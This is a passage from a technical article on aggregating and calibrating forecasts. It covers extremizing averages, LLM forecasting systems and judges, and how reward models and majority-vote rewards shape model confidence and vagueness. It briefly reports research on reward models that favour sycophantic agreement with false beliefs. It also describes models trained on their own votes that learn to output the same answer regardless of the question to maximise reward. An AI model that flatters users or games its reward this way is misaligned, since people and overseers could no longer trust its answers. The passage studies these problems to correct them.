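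The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, used more data sets, and its method made the average less extreme in 18 to 73 per cent of cases. It did so much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. Developers can use this as a practical test of whether to make an average more extreme, which makes sense when all the forecasts are on the same side of the base rate but is riskier when they aren't.

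However, Neyman suspects that we should extremize less when forecasts are very close together, because their closeness suggests that the forecasters relied on the same evidence.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Extremizing helps when a group's forecast is on the correct side of 50% but too close to it. Many forecasters of AI progress were on the wrong side. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities that the experts and superforecasters gave to results AI later achieved.

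| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' 2.3 per cent was bold in that it was far from 50, but it reflected a conservative view of how fast AI would improve. Extremizing would have made their forecast worse, and with a factor of √3 it would have lowered the experts' 8.6 per cent to 1.6. When most members of a group share a mistaken expectation, pushing their average further in the same direction adds to the error.

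On climate technology, the same forecasters expected too much change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

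Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters were less accurate than a rule that predicted no change and a rule that predicted existing trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, but still didn't beat the rule that trends would continue.

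This tournament is good evidence that its participants underestimated AI, because they recorded their forecasts in advance and the scoring includes their failures on other subjects. But it is weak evidence about caution in general, and the four AI results aren't independent tests, since the same rapid improvement in language models was behind all of them.

Todd (2026) found the same pattern in a later review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

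Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but his forecast was still too low. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of those problems.

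Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would stay on a recent, faster trend or return to the older one, so he often chose a number halfway between them. Such a compromise can be reasonable even when it is certain to be wrong. If a slow trend would bring a score to 20 per cent, a fast one to 80, and both are equally likely, then a forecast of 50 has the lowest expected squared error, although it will be wrong by 30 points either way. A forecaster could make this clear by giving a probability for each trend.

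Todd also misjudged how progress would continue. On the kind of steady trend he describes, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who adds 2 points to 10 and expects 12 will be too low. This mistake in extending the trend would have made a forecast too cautious even without averaging.

Moderate forecasts did well on some questions. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and many of them were about test scores and revenue. The review can therefore show that forecasters underestimated how fast those measures would rise, but not how often moderate forecasts fail.

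Famous predictions about AI have a worse record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks 11 of the loudest. By September 2026, five had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site chose these predictions because they were loud. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, even if a cautious forecast of the same event might have been wrong by decades.

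### Experts with one big idea

Bold experts did worse in political forecasting, which has a longer record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. He borrowed the terms "hedgehog" for experts who explained most events with one big idea and "fox" for those who drew on many. Hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and were less accurate than foxes, particularly in long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

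Tetlock recorded the forecasts before the events and counted failures as well as successes, so his result avoids the selection bias that makes a contrarian look wise after one famous success. Among those experts, a bold style was a poor sign of accuracy. The result can't show that a particular bold forecast was unreasonable, or that the same style would fail in a field changing as fast as AI.

It also doesn't count against extremizing, which Tetlock recommended in a paper with Baron and others. A hedgehog becomes confident by following a single line of argument, whereas extremizing is justified when many people with different evidence lean the same way. If ten foxes each say 70 per cent for different reasons, together they may have good grounds for saying 90, even though none of them would alone.

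## Forecasts by language models

A developer can imitate a crowd of forecasters by running one language model ten times on the same question and averaging the answers. Because the runs share their training, they provide less varied information than ten human forecasters would, though each may find different news articles. Each answer is just a probability, so it can be cautious only by being closer to 50 per cent. Researchers disagree about whether such forecasts are too close to 50 per cent.

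### Do models hedge towards 50 per cent?

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) say that AI judges and votes among models do favour cautious claims over bold ones that are right. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model, usually OpenAI's o3, each search the news and give a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, looks into their disagreements, and a final step pushes the result away from 50 per cent.

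That last step is there because, according to Alur and colleagues, language models are too cautious. An event with a true probability of 85 per cent may get a forecast of 60 per cent, and an event that is certain may get 95 per cent. They suspect the cause is training on human feedback, which teaches models to write answers that people rate highly, but they did not compare a model's forecasts before and after such training. They found that rewording the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

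The two published examples are weak evidence. In one, o3 started with a 62 per cent chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over the next month, then lowered this to 60 for various risks. The index rose, but it had risen in about 61 per cent of past months, so 60 was a sensible forecast. In the other, o3 started with a 98 per cent chance that a swimmer would keep a world record for another month, then lowered this to 97 to allow for unknowns. The record's history suggested more than 99 per cent, but this caution added less than 0.001 to the Brier score.

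Another result from Alur and colleagues is evidence against a general habit of hedging. They ran the system on open prediction-market questions, 64 of which closed soon after. On those 64, its Brier score was 0.10 with news search and 0.36 without it. Forecasting 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, so without search the model must have made many forecasts that were confident and wrong.

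### Rescaling an average of ten runs

Their better evidence is that moving the forecasts further from 50% made them more accurate. They tested this on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from data such as share prices and temperatures. They multiplied the log odds by √3, the factor that Neyman and Roughgarden's work suggests for large groups, so they did not have to tune it to these questions.

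| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average log odds of ten runs, rescaled by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Average of ten runs, rescaled by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median, not rescaled | 0.1110 |

The complete system's published score is also 0.1076, so the supervisor may have contributed to it. But the version that rescaled the average log odds could not use the supervisor, and it scored nearly as well.

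Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20 and 40 per cent or between 60 and 80 per cent, because a forecast of 95 per cent has little room to improve.

If models did turn 85% into 60%, a factor of √3 would be much too small, because it raises 60% only to 67%. Getting back to 85% would take a factor of about 4.3. The factor that worked best in hindsight was 2.27, which raises 60% to 72%, so the typical error was milder than the one Alur and colleagues describe.

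Rescaling also improved the superforecasters' forecasts. Their medians, from about eight people per question, were most accurate with a factor of 1.72, close to √3. Pooled forecasts often need this correction, so an average of ten runs might need it even if no single run hedged. The models' best factor was larger, which could mean that they hedge more than people do, but Alur and colleagues fitted both factors to the same 498 questions and give no margin of error for either.

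### A newer model and the opposite result

A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that rescaling by the same factor made forecasts worse. For GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, rescaling raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, an increase of 1.68 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues also tried correcting forecasts using related questions. For each question, a model wrote several others, including its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and stronger and weaker versions of the same claim. GPT-5.1 forecast each of these separately. The researchers then moved every forecast part of the way towards the average of its group, rather than towards 50 per cent. This lowered the Brier score by 0.88 per cent.

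Shrinking a forecast towards its group's average can make it less moderate, because that average can be far from 50 per cent. For example, the chances of four candidates competing for one post average 25 per cent, so moving a forecast of 40 per cent towards that average takes it further from 50. Shrinking the log odds instead of the probabilities towards the group's average made the score 2.31 per cent worse.

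Moving every forecast slightly towards zero improved the score by 1.21 per cent. This makes forecasts above 50 more moderate and forecasts below 50 bolder, so the improvement suggests that GPT-5.1's probabilities were a little too high rather than too extreme. All these changes are small, and Yuan and colleagues do not report whether any of them is statistically significant.

A system described by Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, runs Gemini 3.1 Pro five times, averages the log odds, and shrinks the result towards 50 per cent. The average hardly moves when the runs agree and moves further when they are far apart. Murphy set the strength of the shrinkage by testing it on past questions.

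Shrinking the forecasts improved the accuracy score on 113 Metaculus questions, but on 400 ForecastBench questions the best amount of shrinkage was none. Murphy attributes the ForecastBench result to market prices and data tools, which keep the runs close together, though the comparison of averaging methods didn't use market prices. The method could only pull forecasts inward or leave them unchanged, so the result doesn't show whether pushing them outward would have helped.

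A later calibration step, which included an adjustment for each source of questions, could make forecasts bolder or more cautious. It had no significant overall effect on the full system, which suggests that these forecasts were neither much too bold nor much too cautious. However, forecasts were too bold on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and too cautious on questions from DBnomics, a statistical database. A simple statistical tool produced the DBnomics forecasts, so their caution is not evidence about language models.

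### Why the corrections disagree

The clearest difference between the two tests of √3 is that Alur and colleagues rescaled an average of ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues, judging by their formula and the starting score, rescaled single runs. One sentence in Yuan and colleagues' paper does call the forecasts averages. For a single forecaster, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor is 1 instead of √3, because there is nothing to pool.

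Single runs are also noisy. When GPT-5.1 forecast an event and its opposite separately, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by a root-mean-square average of about 22 percentage points. Noise makes some forecasts too bold, and rescaling then makes those forecasts even bolder.

Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and two runs of a model give 45 and 95 per cent. Multiplying the log odds of each forecast by √3 turns them into 41 and 99 per cent, which worsens their expected Brier score from 0.23 to 0.25. Averaging the original forecasts gives 70 per cent, and rescaling that average in the same way gives 81 per cent, which improves the expected score from 0.17 to 0.16. So a model's single forecasts can be too bold even when their average is too cautious.

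Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 ten times on each question and found that the plain average lowered the Brier score by 6.57 per cent. They did not report the effect of rescaling that average, although they had the data to check it.

The two tests also used different mixes of questions. Only 76 of the 498 questions in the earlier test came from prediction markets, while Yuan and colleagues gave market questions half the total weight. If models are too bold on market questions, as Murphy found for Polymarket, this heavier weighting would make rescaling look worse in the later test. Rescaling is also a bad fit for questions about share prices, where every method that Murphy compared did about as well as forecasting 50 per cent each time. Moving a forecast from 60 to 67 per cent on what amounts to a coin toss increases the average error.

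GPT-5.1 may also be better calibrated than o3. Its prompt included a warning that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have made it more cautious, so the failure of rescaling is more striking. But nobody has published a test of both models on the same questions with the same correction. The quality of the search could also matter, since bolder forecasts are justified when a model finds strong evidence.

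A factor fitted to past forecasts isn't always better than one derived from theory. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to an older set of forecasting questions, it scored 0.1104 on ForecastBench, worse than the 0.1076 for the untuned factor of √3 (lower is better).

### Models as judges of forecasts

A developer can ask a model to read all ten forecasts with their reasoning and decide between them, instead of adjusting an average by formula. This is close to the test missing for LLM judges in general, because the candidates differ in how bold they are and the outcome later shows which was most accurate. Alur and colleagues compared three versions of this approach against a plain average.

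| How ten forecasts became one | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model chose the best one | 0.1191 |
| A model read them all and wrote a new one | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor searched for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The model that chose one forecast did about as well as a random draw, which scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. It seems to have been barely able to recognise the best forecast. A judge that must pick one candidate is also at a disadvantage compared with averaging, which always beats the typical run by the variance of the runs. The variance implied by the published scores means that the runs usually lay six to eight percentage points from their average.

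Alur and colleagues read the reasoning of the model that merged the forecasts and concluded that it gave too much weight to outliers, which would be the opposite of favouring the middle. Their figures only partly fit this explanation. On a yes-or-no question, the most accurate forecasts are always at one end of the range and the least accurate at the other. The merged forecast was at least as accurate as the three best on 7.8 per cent of questions, and no more accurate than the three worst on 6.2 per cent. On the rest it lay in between, so it seldom went all the way to an outlier.

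A few large errors could explain why merging did worse than averaging. Over all 498 questions, the merged forecasts' squared errors totalled only about 1.4 more than those of the averaged forecasts, and a single completely wrong forecast adds 1. Alur and colleagues give no significance tests for these comparisons. They also don't report whether the forecasts the model chose were closer to 50 per cent than those it passed over, which would directly test for a bias towards caution.

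The supervisor instead identified what the runs disagreed about, searched for the answer and proposed a new forecast. The system used this forecast only if the supervisor reported high confidence, and otherwise kept the average. The gain may therefore come partly from intervening less often, as it did for the classifier that overturned majority votes in He and colleagues' experiment.

One of Murphy's examples shows why looking up a fact can help a judge more than comparing arguments. Five runs forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and their average was 57 per cent. One run found that the site used fixed map images, which take years to update, and it ended at 28 per cent. The other four missed this. The site did not make the change in time, so a judge that distrusted outliers would have discarded the best forecast. By checking how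 the site produced its maps, a judge could have confirmed that forecast.

Searching does not always help, however. Murphy briefly tried a similar method, in which a model read the reasoning from all five runs and could search for more information. This did worse than a plain average.

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 as a judge of its own related forecasts, which often contradicted each other. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least five, although every win by at least five is also a win by at least one. When they gave GPT-5.1 the questions and probabilities without the earlier reasoning and required it to make the forecasts consistent, it made them fully consistent but worsened the Brier score by 3.98 per cent. When they included the reasoning and used a different prompt that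 allowed inconsistency, it improved the score by 5.83 per cent, slightly less than the 6.57 per cent improvement from averaging ten runs.

Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model for this task using real outcomes, and it lowered the score by 9.32 per cent. Its advantage over the plain average could be due to chance (p = 0.21). A model trained in the same way but shown only the numbers lowered the score by just 2.67 per cent, so most of the benefit came from reading the reasoning behind each forecast.

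### Discussion among forecasting models

Models can also judge each other's forecasts by discussing them. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested groups of three models on 202 Metaculus questions. Each model made its own forecast, then read the other two forecasts with their reasoning and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of these models. In some groups all three models received the same background information, while in others each model received a different part of it. The group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

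| Group | Brier score before and after discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed models, same information | 0.162 → 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Mixed models, different information | 0.153 → 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Copies, same information | 0.171 → 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Copies, different information | 0.169 → 0.170 | 0.90 |

Discussion helped the mixed groups by similar amounts, but only one gain was statistically significant. That gain would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a simple correction for testing four groups. Copies gained nothing, as in the experiments on exam questions. Schneider and Schramm had expected models with different information to gain the most, because they had more to tell each other. But the background information did not improve the models' independent forecasts either, so it may have contained little worth sharing.

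Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches were played. The models received only the team names and the question format. They first made separate forecasts, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds, with instructions to try to agree on a winner and a probability.

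The agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of the separate ones in 31 of the 44 events. They did not differ significantly in accuracy from Polymarket's prices, even though traders knew about injuries and recent form and the models did not. Gemini's separate forecasts were even more accurate, so the group would have done better to follow Gemini. But nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini would forecast best, since it had been the weakest of the three models at some of the other tasks Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues set.

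Neither study reports whether discussion moved forecasts towards 50 per cent or away from it. Schneider and Schramm's calibration curves show no clear direction, but their Brier scores faintly suggest movement away from 50 per cent. Bolder forecasts make good scores better and bad scores worse, which widens the spread of scores. The spread grew after discussion in three of the four kinds of group. For copies with different information, the standard deviation rose from 0.214 to 0.234 while the average hardly changed.

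At the World Cup, Polymarket's favourites won 35 of the 44 events. A discussion that only made the models more confident in the favourites would have improved most of their forecasts. Neither study compared discussion with rescaling the average forecast, which would be a useful test and takes almost no computation. If rescaling gave the same gain, the discussion would have added confidence to the models' forecasts but no information.

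### Models against superforecasters and markets

Alur and colleagues' complete system scored 0.1076 on their 498 questions and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The system was still ahead when they rescaled the superforecasters' medians by the best-scoring factor.

Models did less well on ForecastBench's public leaderboard, which uses the Brier index. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for difficulty. Higher is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores about 50. On 20 April 2026, superforecasters led with 70.9. The best AI system, from the company Cassi, had 67.9, and versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20 had 67.8.

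Murphy's system scored 71.0 on questions from late 2025, level with the superforecasters. The test used past questions, with filters to keep later information out of the search results, and the superforecasters had answered a different set. Newer models have come out since April, so the remaining gap may have closed.

Much of the leading models' accuracy on market questions comes from the crowd's forecasts. The systems that Murphy compared all received the current market price or crowd forecast for those questions, and only Murphy's own system did significantly better than copying it. Showing that system the price raised its Brier index on market questions from 77.1 to 84.2. Staying close to the crowd is a good policy for a model that has little to add, but a high score earned this way doesn't show that the model can tell when the crowd is wrong.

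Alur and colleagues measured how much information their system added to the market price, using 1,610 forecasts on busy prediction markets. The market price scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, where lower is better. The best blend gave the market price about two thirds of the weight and scored 0.106. So if the market price was 40 per cent and the system's forecast was 70, the best forecast was about 50. The system's departures from the market price contained real information, but they were on average about three times too large.

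Alur and colleagues had no outcomes for 1,750 markets that were still open, so they scored the system by how close its forecasts came to the market price. News search reduced the average squared distance between forecast and price from 0.091 to 0.052. They reason that closeness is a fair sign of quality on average because prices are usually well informed. But on any question where the market was wrong, this score would penalise a bold forecast that was right.

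## What models learn when these judgments are the reward

A score that penalises bold forecasts for departing from the market does little harm if developers use it only to compare systems, but using it as a training reward also changes how future models answer.

Such training usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. If training struck the best possible balance between reward and penalty, each answer's new probability would be proportional to

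starting probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model answers vaguely half the time, and a judge scores its vague answers 0.5 higher than its specific ones. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a vague answer by exp(5), or about 148, so the model ends up answering vaguely 99 per cent of the time. A stronger penalty, with β at 0.5, would hold it to 73 per cent. With the weaker penalty, even a style that began in 1 per cent of answers would reach 60 per cent.

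Developers can get a similar effect without training by having the model write several answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. If half the model's answers are vague and the judge always scores those higher, the answer kept from eight will be specific only when all eight are, which happens on average once in 256 attempts.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), while studying models that agree with users' false beliefs. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(reward / β) among the starting model's answers. This condition differs from earning a higher average reward because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores.

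Suppose half of a model's answers are cautious and always score 1. Of the bold answers, 90 per cent score 0.8 and 10 per cent score 1.5. Cautious answers have the higher average, and gentle training, with β at 1, raises their share to 53 per cent. Stronger training, with β at 0.1, cuts their share to 6 per cent because the model learns to give the bold answers that score 1.5. But if the judge avoided the top of its scale and gave those answers 1.1 instead, the same training would raise the cautious share to 72 per cent. A judge that avoids top marks could therefore do more damage in training than its average scores suggest.

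In each round of real training, the developer usually makes a single update, which moves the model only part of the way to this optimum, as *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The long-run result depends on which model the penalty compares against. Suppose "Venus" starts at 60 per cent and "Mercury" at 40, "Venus" earns a reward of 1, and β is 1. One complete round of training, which reaches the optimum, takes "Venus" to 80 per cent. If the penalty always compares against the original model, further rounds leave it there, as *SIMIT* (2026) shows for rewards based on a majority vote. If the penalty compares against the latest model instead, "Venus" reaches 92 per cent after the second complete round and 99.6 after the fifth.

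### How a dislike of hedging spreads

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced a bias against hedged wording through three stages of training, starting with the human comparisons used to train an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47 per cent of the texts that raters preferred and 5.02 per cent of those they rejected. Raters did not favour expressions of certainty either, with 2.72 per cent of preferred texts and 2.95 per cent of rejected ones containing them.

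The reward model's preferences were much stronger than the human raters'. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with replies made of phrases such as "I think it's". Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a plain phrase should beat an uncertain one 99.7 per cent of the time. The comparison with the human data is rough, because the raters saw whole texts that differed in many other ways.

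The last stage looked at trained models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The versions trained without human feedback used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, and the versions trained with it did the opposite. The companies changed other things between versions, so human feedback may not be the cause, but the difference is what we would expect from the reward model's scores.

Hedges from these older models did signal that an answer was less likely to be right. Across nine models answering four-option questions, 53 per cent of answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32 per cent of those that expressed uncertainty. Training that removes hedges removes this information. People also treat plain statements as confident ones. Participants relied on plain answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

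Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models more directly by attaching random confidence scores to identical answers. The models consistently gave higher rewards to answers with scores between 7 and 10 than to the same answers with scores between 0 and 3, whether people had originally preferred or rejected the answer. This preference for stated confidence goes beyond the dislike of hedges that Zhou and colleagues found.

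Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model on both answers from each human comparison, each with a high and a low confidence score. It learns to prefer high confidence on the answer people chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. The other correction leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the confidence statement, scores the answer, and calculates

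score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5),

where the average covers recent answers and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 when the model states 90 per cent confidence and 1.2 when it states 10 per cent. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 and 0.8.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The model reasoned in writing on the counting questions and answered the common-sense ones directly.

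| Training | Counting objects: accuracy | Calibration error | Common sense: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None with a reward model | 54.0 | 45.5 | 71.8 | 20.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 63.4 | 36.5 | 76.4 | 17.3 |
| Retrained reward model | 70.3 | 28.6 | 77.1 | 12.1 |
| Adjusted reward | 69.6 | 25.3 | 77.0 | 4.6 |

After ordinary training, accuracy and calibration error on the counting questions add up to 99.9, as we would expect if the model claimed near-total confidence every time. The corrections did little to lower that confidence. Even with the adjusted reward, the sum is 94.9, and much of the drop in calibration error came from better accuracy.

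After ordinary training, Llama's calibration error fell on nine of 12 tests, again because the model got more answers right. Mistral 7B's error usually rose slightly. Leng and colleagues, however, say that ordinary training made calibration worse.

Both corrections also rely on a judgment of quality that may be biased. If the reward model marks down a bold claim that is right, the adjusted reward teaches the model to state low confidence in it. The formula also makes the reward linear in confidence, so a model does best to claim 100 per cent confidence when it expects its answer to score above average, and 0 otherwise. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would have the same effect. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 penalised hedges on both right and wrong answers, so newer reward models still need some correction.

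### Majority votes as rewards

A majority-vote reward ignores wording and favours the most common answer, so it tests caution in the choice of answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model write 64 answers to each question, took the most common one as correct, and trained the model on 32 of the answers. With no answer key, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9 per cent, although it got slightly worse at graduate-level science questions. The trained model's individual answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so training did more than teach it to reproduce those votes.

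This is surprising, because the vote on AIME 2024 was right only 37 per cent of the time at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92 per cent of the rewards were still right because the model's mistakes were so varied. Suppose the correct answer is 5, and of 20 answers, four are 8, two are 5, and the other 14 are all different and wrong. The vote chooses 8, so the 14 stray answers rightly get no reward, which makes 70 per cent of the rewards right. But the two correct answers also get no reward, while the four that say 8 get the full reward. Training can therefore favour a popular mistake over a correct minority answer even when most of the rewards are right.

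Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Each update combines what the model learned from many questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch of their main training run, the vote was wrong on 76 questions. They calculated that the update would still make the model more accurate on 82 per cent of these, because what it learned from the other questions outweighed the wrong label.

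The errors cancel only if they differ from question to question. To show this, Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the update under various rewards with its direction under the true answers. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. (The figures are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1.)

| Reward | Similarity to training on true answers |
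|---|---|
| True answers, with 20% of the marks flipped at random | 1.011 |
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
| A learned reward model | 0.982 |
| True answers, with 20% of the marks flipped by a rule about length | 0.287 |
| Length of the answer alone | −0.415 |

Wrong marks did a great deal of harm when they followed a rule, but the same share of random wrong marks did none. A judge that often makes random errors about bold claims might therefore do less damage than one with a slight but consistent bias toward caution. A general bias toward textbook answers would also count as a rule, even though each textbook error concerns a different fact. The reward model's shortfall was small, but that was for a single update on mathematics problems, and small errors in the same direction add up over many updates.

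### How the gains turn into agreement

A model trained long enough on its own votes can learn to agree with itself without being right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that early gains matched those from training on true answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. It received the highest possible reward for this because every sample agreed.

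*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions that gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. For one problem, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but still answered 0.

The penalty for straying did not prevent the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, but its weight was only 0.001. If that weight is β in the formula, a reward advantage of 0.01 would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000. They recommend stopping training when performance peaks on a small set of questions with known answers. In experiments by He and colleagues, who tuned five rewards based on agreement or the model's own confidence, nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse.

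Part of the problem is how GRPO, a popular training method, calculates the size of each correction. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an answer earns 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 20 answers are "Venus", each "Venus" gets +0.82 and each "Mercury" gets −1.22. If 19 are "Venus", each of those gets only +0.23, but the lone "Mercury" gets −4.36. *JURY-RL* (2026) gives this growing penalty on dissent as one reason the answers converge. It still uses the vote to select an answer, but uses a formal proof to determine whether that answer earns the reward.

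### What happens to a correct minority

Average accuracy can rise while correct minority answers disappear. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems as models trained on majority votes. Across three small models, accuracy fell on 21.6 per cent of problems, and the models learned to solve only 0.7 per cent from scratch. The comparison is a little unfair, because a problem counted as learned only if the model could not solve it before, while any substantial loss of accuracy could count as a decline. Most of the overall gain came from problems the models could already solve some of the time.

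The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, it got worse at 53.8 per cent of the problems, while Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8 per cent. Llama's overall accuracy still rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. On the problems it ended up getting wrong, the correct answer had won about 58 per cent of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third.

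Lin and colleagues noticed that the winning answer changes often at first and then settles shortly before accuracy falls. They used this as a warning sign because it requires no answer key. While the winner keeps changing, their method reduces the winner's reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. "Mercury" would receive this reward with eight votes out of 20, but not with three. Once a contested question has settled, the method often skips it. On Llama, the method cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent, and average accuracy over four benchmarks rose to 29.2 per cent, compared with 24.1 for ordinary majority-vote training.

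Wilson and colleagues found much less damage. They tested their model on difficult problems that were not in its training set. Its majority vote had been wrong on 66 of these, and 13 of those became right after training. Only 4.4 per cent of the votes that had been right became wrong. The two results are compatible because Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the problems they tested, so the same wrong label could do harm each time, whereas Wilson and colleagues used a large and varied training set. Wilson and colleagues also trained a Qwen3 model of the same size as the one that suffered least in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

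Even so, Wilson and colleagues' model improved more when they used true answers as the reward than when they used votes. Training on votes raised the accuracy of its majority vote on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5 per cent.

### Would training make answers vaguer?

Training has demonstrably made models express more confidence and give more consistent answers, but the claim that it also makes them vaguer is still a prediction. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61 per cent of the time, and the formula gives two very different estimates of what training on those scores would do.

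If every question had the same odds of 61 to 39, the vague answer would score about 0.45 higher than the specific one. With β at 0.1, a model that started out vague half the time would end up vague in 99 per cent of its answers. But the reward models may have strongly preferred the vague answer on 61 per cent of the questions and the specific answer on the rest. Training would then make the model vaguer on the first group and more specific on the second, and the overall share of vague answers would rise only to about 61 per cent.

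Sycophancy is the closest comparison. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement with a false belief above a correction, and that optimising for those scores changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop it from becoming more common. The same method could work for vagueness, as long as the penalty applied only when the model could have given a more specific correct answer.

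A direct test would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model corrected for vagueness. If only the first became vaguer on questions it could answer precisely, the reward would be the cause.

### Rewards for being right

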